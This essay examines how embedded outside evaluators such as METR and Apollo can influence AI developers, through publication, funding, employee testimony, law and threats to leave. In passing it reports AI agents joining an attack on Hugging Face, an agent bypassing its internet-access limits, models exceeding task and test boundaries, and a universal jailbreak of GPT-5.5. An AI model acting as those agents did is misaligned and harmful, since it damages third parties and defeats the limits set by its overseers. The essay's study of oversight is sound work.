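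The lack of standards is a weak defence. The open letter and the GovAI paper had been public for two months by then, and Anthropic had already given METR much broader access. Altman's promise also did not depend on an industry standard, since OpenAI knows what access its own employees have. Ahmad's point is stronger, because an evaluator testing a specific claim may not need to see everything. But the METR evaluator at Anthropic found flaws that would have been hard to specify in advance, and a narrow scope makes finding such flaws less likely.

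### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank knows its risks better than any outsider can from a distance, so regulators send people in to spot dangerous risk-taking early. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. Savings associations took more risks after their supervisors left Little Rock, which suggests that a supervisor's presence can matter.

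However, METR lacks bank supervisors' right of entry and their power to impose penalties. Anthropic selected it and invited it in. The New York Fed's examiners were wary of upsetting Goldman Sachs even though they had these powers, and METR has more reason to be wary of upsetting Anthropic because it depends on the company's consent.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected mainly to the size of the team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also having to design their own tests. Six is more than the minimum of two resident inspectors that American regulators station at each nuclear plant, but those inspectors check a fairly stable plant against detailed rules. METR has to work out what to test at a company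 whose systems change constantly.

The comparison is also imperfect when it comes to later jobs. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. Charnock and colleagues cite this rule, but the cooling-off period they propose would apply to jobs with the developer's competitors. That would protect the developer's secrets, but an evaluator could still hope for a job at the developer itself.

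METR can publish what it finds, which gives it an advantage over bank examiners, whose criticism often stays confidential. But an examiner can order a bank to fix a problem without making the finding public, and METR has no such power over AI developers. A redaction that would hardly matter to an examiner could therefore leave METR with no way to apply pressure.

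## Whether outside evaluators can change what AI developers do

Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions. An evaluator can give its findings weight by publishing them, refusing to vouch for a model, or leaving. It may also get help from people the developer has more reason to fear, such as the developer's own staff, customers and investors, or a government.

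### What outside review has changed so far

The clearest changes outside evaluators have brought about are repairs to security flaws. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online for users. OpenAI counted this among the "real-world security improvements" it described in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers needed little leverage, because a company that sells software does not want attackers to take over its customers' accounts.

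METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026 and found weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, Reuters reported.

Their investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can gain time and data by objecting. According to METR (2026), the team first spent two days at OpenAI, and OpenAI let it return after it raised questions about how the company had put together the data. When the team's second report to OpenAI noted that the data was incomplete, the company invited it back again, for a total of six days, and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. The final report, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

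The investigators had much less say over which questions they examined. Redwood Research states that the agreement covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, but excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, and the quality of the planned remedies. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own analysis, but METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it has since improved its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. The attack would have given it good reason to do so even without an outside investigation.

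### Where the decisions to pause came from

OpenAI seems to have based its decisions to stop or delay work mostly on its own observations. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused access to a model after staff using it saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI added new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The company disclosed this eight days before METR and Redwood published their report, so it was not responding to press coverage of the report. However, the two groups were already sharing findings with OpenAI privately, and those may have influenced its decision. OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent in training bypassed limits on its internet access,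 according to the Press Trust of India.

OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. ITPro reported that the new agent had gone beyond the scope of its tasks. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, attributed the decision to internal safety tests.

Outsiders helped find some of the incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found cases of models going beyond the boundaries of a test. But Hugging Face was the victim of the attack, and the partners were companies running tests. None of them worked inside OpenAI or had the job of judging its safety.

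Embedded evaluators could still make a difference. OpenAI made all these decisions before it signed its November agreements. Managers might also take their own failed tests more seriously if they knew METR could read the records, though to outsiders the company would seem to have acted on its own.

### Publication

Publication is the strongest tool evaluators have at present, and it works mainly by informing people with more power. On 9 September 2026, two weeks after the Hugging Face report, US Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman. Blumenthal (2026) cited METR's findings and asked whether OpenAI had restricted the investigation, since *The New York Times* had reported that OpenAI supplied data on only one week of the agents' activity. He also used the episode to argue for his bill to make independent audits mandatory.

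Three days later Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio noted that his promise followed both the details of the attack and a similar promise by Anthropic. Bad publicity and a rival's example probably both influenced him, but it is hard to say which mattered more.

Outsiders other than evaluators can publish findings too. Blumenthal's letter also describes researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers could see these posts because the agents had left them on the public internet. METR and Redwood had far better access to OpenAI's records, but they saw only what OpenAI had agreed to show them.

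Until recently, developers had a good deal of control over what evaluators wrote. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of METR's tests on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's newer agreement with Anthropic does not require the company's approval.

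Even an unedited report has an effect only if someone reads it and can act on it. METR's finding that Anthropic had understated how fast its work was accelerating led people in the field to call for regulation. If critical reports became routine, journalists and senators might take less notice of them, and the same finding would put less pressure on the company.

### Refusing to vouch for a model

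In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. AISI judged the model the most capable in the world at individual hacking tasks. OpenAI planned to sell it to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats such safeguards across many requests.

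OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. It released the model even though AISI could not properly test that version to see whether this was true.

The safeguards may have been good. But OpenAI did not need AISI's approval, even though AISI had a government's backing and had made a serious finding. An evaluator's refusal to vouch for a model hurts the developer only if a customer, an insurer or a regulator is waiting for the evaluator's answer. Transformer similarly concluded that testing achieves little if evaluators cannot verify safety and the company has no duty to listen to them.

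Developers can also leave evaluators with too little time to reach a firm opinion. SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra in five business days and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Evaluators often need 20 business days, according to a voluntary standard that several of them have adopted. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

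A rushed evaluator may truthfully report that it found no serious problem, and readers may mistake this for approval. The evaluator therefore needs to be able to say how little it could check. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), calls OpenAI's agreement to let it do so an essential part of their arrangement. This gives Apollo modest leverage, because a report full of questions OpenAI would not let it answer would embarrass the company.

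### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Every embedded evaluator so far is there at a developer's invitation. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases also approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams. A company might use that right only to exclude people who pose a security risk, but it could also exclude the critics it finds most inconvenient.

Anthropic directly pays Accenture for the work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Since December 2025, the two companies have also run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers. Both arrangements give Accenture a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, and the sales partnership may well be the more important one. NPR found that the companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address this conflict of interest.

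According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic said on its blog that it was paying because the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Such funding would be closer to the arrangement that led auditors in Gujarat to report honestly, although a pooled fund alone would not include that experiment's random assignment and back-checks.

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, so no single developer could put it out of business by withholding a fee. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

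Developers can still withhold access, and METR acknowledged in one report that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff, and some people who worked on the report had close personal relationships with such staff. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

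Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met before. An evaluator who knew nobody at the leading companies might also know too little about how they train models. Having a second team check the evaluators' work seems more promising than looking for evaluators without ties, provided the developer does not choose the second team too.

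### Employees who talk to evaluators

Employees can tell evaluators where to look, and they can also pressure a company themselves. CNBC reported that Amodei called for slower development after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that one of those resignations caught lawmakers' attention. Skilled researchers are scarce and can speak with authority about their employer, so a company may worry more about losing them than about losing an evaluator.

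In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

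Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang thought the dismissals would teach other employees not to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

OpenAI disputes this. It says an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited people familiar with the matter who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

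Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. Someone who works with investigators every day could share too much, and a company could use a real but minor breach as a pretext. In either case, the effect on the remaining staff matters to evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI generally keeps such matters private, as employers normally do, but this leaves engineers unsure what they can safely tell METR.

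California law only partly protects safety employees who speak candidly to outside evaluators. Since January 2026, large AI developers in the state may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but the list does not include private evaluators. A legislature could add accredited evaluators, so that employees could be candid with them without relying on the developer's goodwill.

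### Customers, investors and insurers

Customers could withhold a lot of money from AI developers, but the dangers that embedded evaluators study may not affect them much. Tom's Guide reported that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to break into systems fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the normal ChatGPT setup. A bank that uses ChatGPT might reasonably conclude that the Hugging Face attack doesn't concern it. The people at risk from a model that a developer uses internally are mostly outsiders, who have no business to withdraw from the developer.

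Investors could gain more influence if OpenAI lists its shares as planned. A company that sells shares to the American public has to disclose important risks, and investors can sue it for misleading them. OpenAI would then find it awkward to leave an evaluator's published finding out of its prospectus. But investors mainly want to avoid losing money, and some might prefer a company that takes more risks to release its models sooner.

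Insurers may eventually have a more direct interest in the evaluators' work. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that insurers cannot price catastrophic AI risks today because they have no trusted outside assessment. If they had one, a bad assessment could raise a developer's premiums or leave it uninsured. The market the article describes does not yet exist. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that helped draft the bill the article supports.

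### What the law adds

European regulators have had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission could start enforcing the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

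Experts the Commission appoints would therefore have a right of access backed by a serious penalty. The Act gives private evaluators much less, since it recommends that large developers use them but does not require it, according to NPR. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. The model that contributed most to the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

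US law is still mostly about creating a profession of evaluators. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Illinois has a measure on outside audits, SB 315. NPR reported around the end of September that no law required third-party evaluations.

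Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in July. It would license verification organisations to judge whether developers' safety plans keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports this part of the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed both California bills.

Licensing would help only if it changed whom evaluators had to please. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". Licensed evaluators could do the same if developers still chose and paid them, as Gujarat's factories once did with their auditors. To prevent this, the government could assign evaluators itself or revoke the licences of those who missed obvious problems.

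Courts may act before any of these schemes is working. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its four agreements. ITPro reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court may take years to rule on these allegations, but a state that sues can usually demand internal documents and question staff under oath, which no embedded evaluator can do. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has also begun investigating the main AI developers.

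Lawsuits could also make evaluators' work harder, because a developer that expects a prosecutor to read an evaluator's notes may show the evaluator less. The law could protect candid notes while requiring evaluators to report serious dangers, though legislators would have to decide which dangers are serious enough to report.

### What it would cost a developer to lose its evaluator

An evaluator's threat to leave is weaker when the developer can replace it, just as a threat to stop supplying an army is weaker when the army can buy rifles elsewhere. The developer loses only the value that the replacement can't provide.

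Suppose, with invented numbers, a respected evaluator is worth 100 to a developer, mostly in public trust, and the developer would lose 50 by delaying a product to fix a problem the evaluator has found. The developer is sure the evaluator will leave if the developer does nothing.

| After the evaluator leaves | Loss to the developer | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes its place | 100 | Yes |
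| An equally respected evaluator takes its place | 0 | No |
| A less respected evaluator, worth 70, takes its place | 30 | No |
| The same replacement comes, but the first evaluator explains why it left, so the replacement is worth only 40 | 60 | Yes |

The last row shows why the right to publish matters even to an evaluator that plans to leave. If a contract stops it from explaining its reasons, the developer can announce that the project has ended and introduce a replacement. OpenAI already has four evaluators, so if one left without explaining why, the company would lose that evaluator's expertise but could still say that it hosted independent assessors.

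Good replacements for an outside evaluator are scarce for now. Freedman put the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. But the field is attracting money quickly. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that mainly measures how well models do professional work, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. As the field grows, developers will find it easier to replace an evaluator that objects, unless the newcomers insist on the same terms.

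Evaluators could agree on those terms in advance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that evaluators have to decide which terms they have the dignity to refuse. If every respected organisation refused to work without the right to disclose redactions, a developer would have to grant that right or hire an evaluator few people trusted. American competition law sometimes forbids rival firms from jointly refusing to deal with a customer, so evaluators would need legal advice before organising anything like a boycott. The September open letter on embedding evaluators is a safer start, because each organisation can decide independently whether to follow it.

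The evaluator also has to be willing to leave. If METR left Anthropic, it would lose access to information it could not get anywhere else. Anthropic knows this, just as Egypt knew that Washington wanted passage through the Suez Canal. An evaluator could make a threat to leave more believable by publishing beforehand the circumstances in which it would do so, such as a refusal to let it speak to staff privately. Staying in those circumstances would then hurt its reputation.

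### The case for refusing to take part

Some people might conclude that evaluators should not enter on these terms, because officials who believe that independent experts are watching may feel less need to pass a law. If so, evaluators with a narrow scope and no power to compel anything would have helped prevent oversight that could have worked. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. The American Psychological Association similarly lent its name to interrogations, and government lawyers used the reassurance that professionals were present.

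This argument also has a moral version. Someone who thinks it is wrong to build such powerful systems this quickly may not want to help a developer do it more smoothly, even if someone else would take the job. The objection is strongest against work like Goodfire's, because finding faults in a training run may help the company train better models as well as safer ones.

The comparison with the psychologists is unfair to METR in one important respect, because METR has examined Anthropic's work and publicly contradicted the company, whereas the association approved of work it had not examined. METR's reports have also given supporters of regulation something to cite, as Blumenthal did. California passed its two laws in the same month that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, so those promises did not stop legislation there. The argument for refusing is stronger in Washington,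 because the administration has chosen a voluntary accord.

Much depends on whether evaluators can tell the public what they were unable to check. If they can, an official who uses their presence as a reason to do nothing has at least been warned about the gaps. If they cannot, refusing to take part is much easier to justify, because the developer benefits from their reputation while the public learns little.

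Evaluators who refuse to work with a developer can still investigate from outside. The researchers who found the agents' posts on the German website had no agreement limiting their questions. But they could find only what had reached the public internet, and could not examine the unreleased prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.
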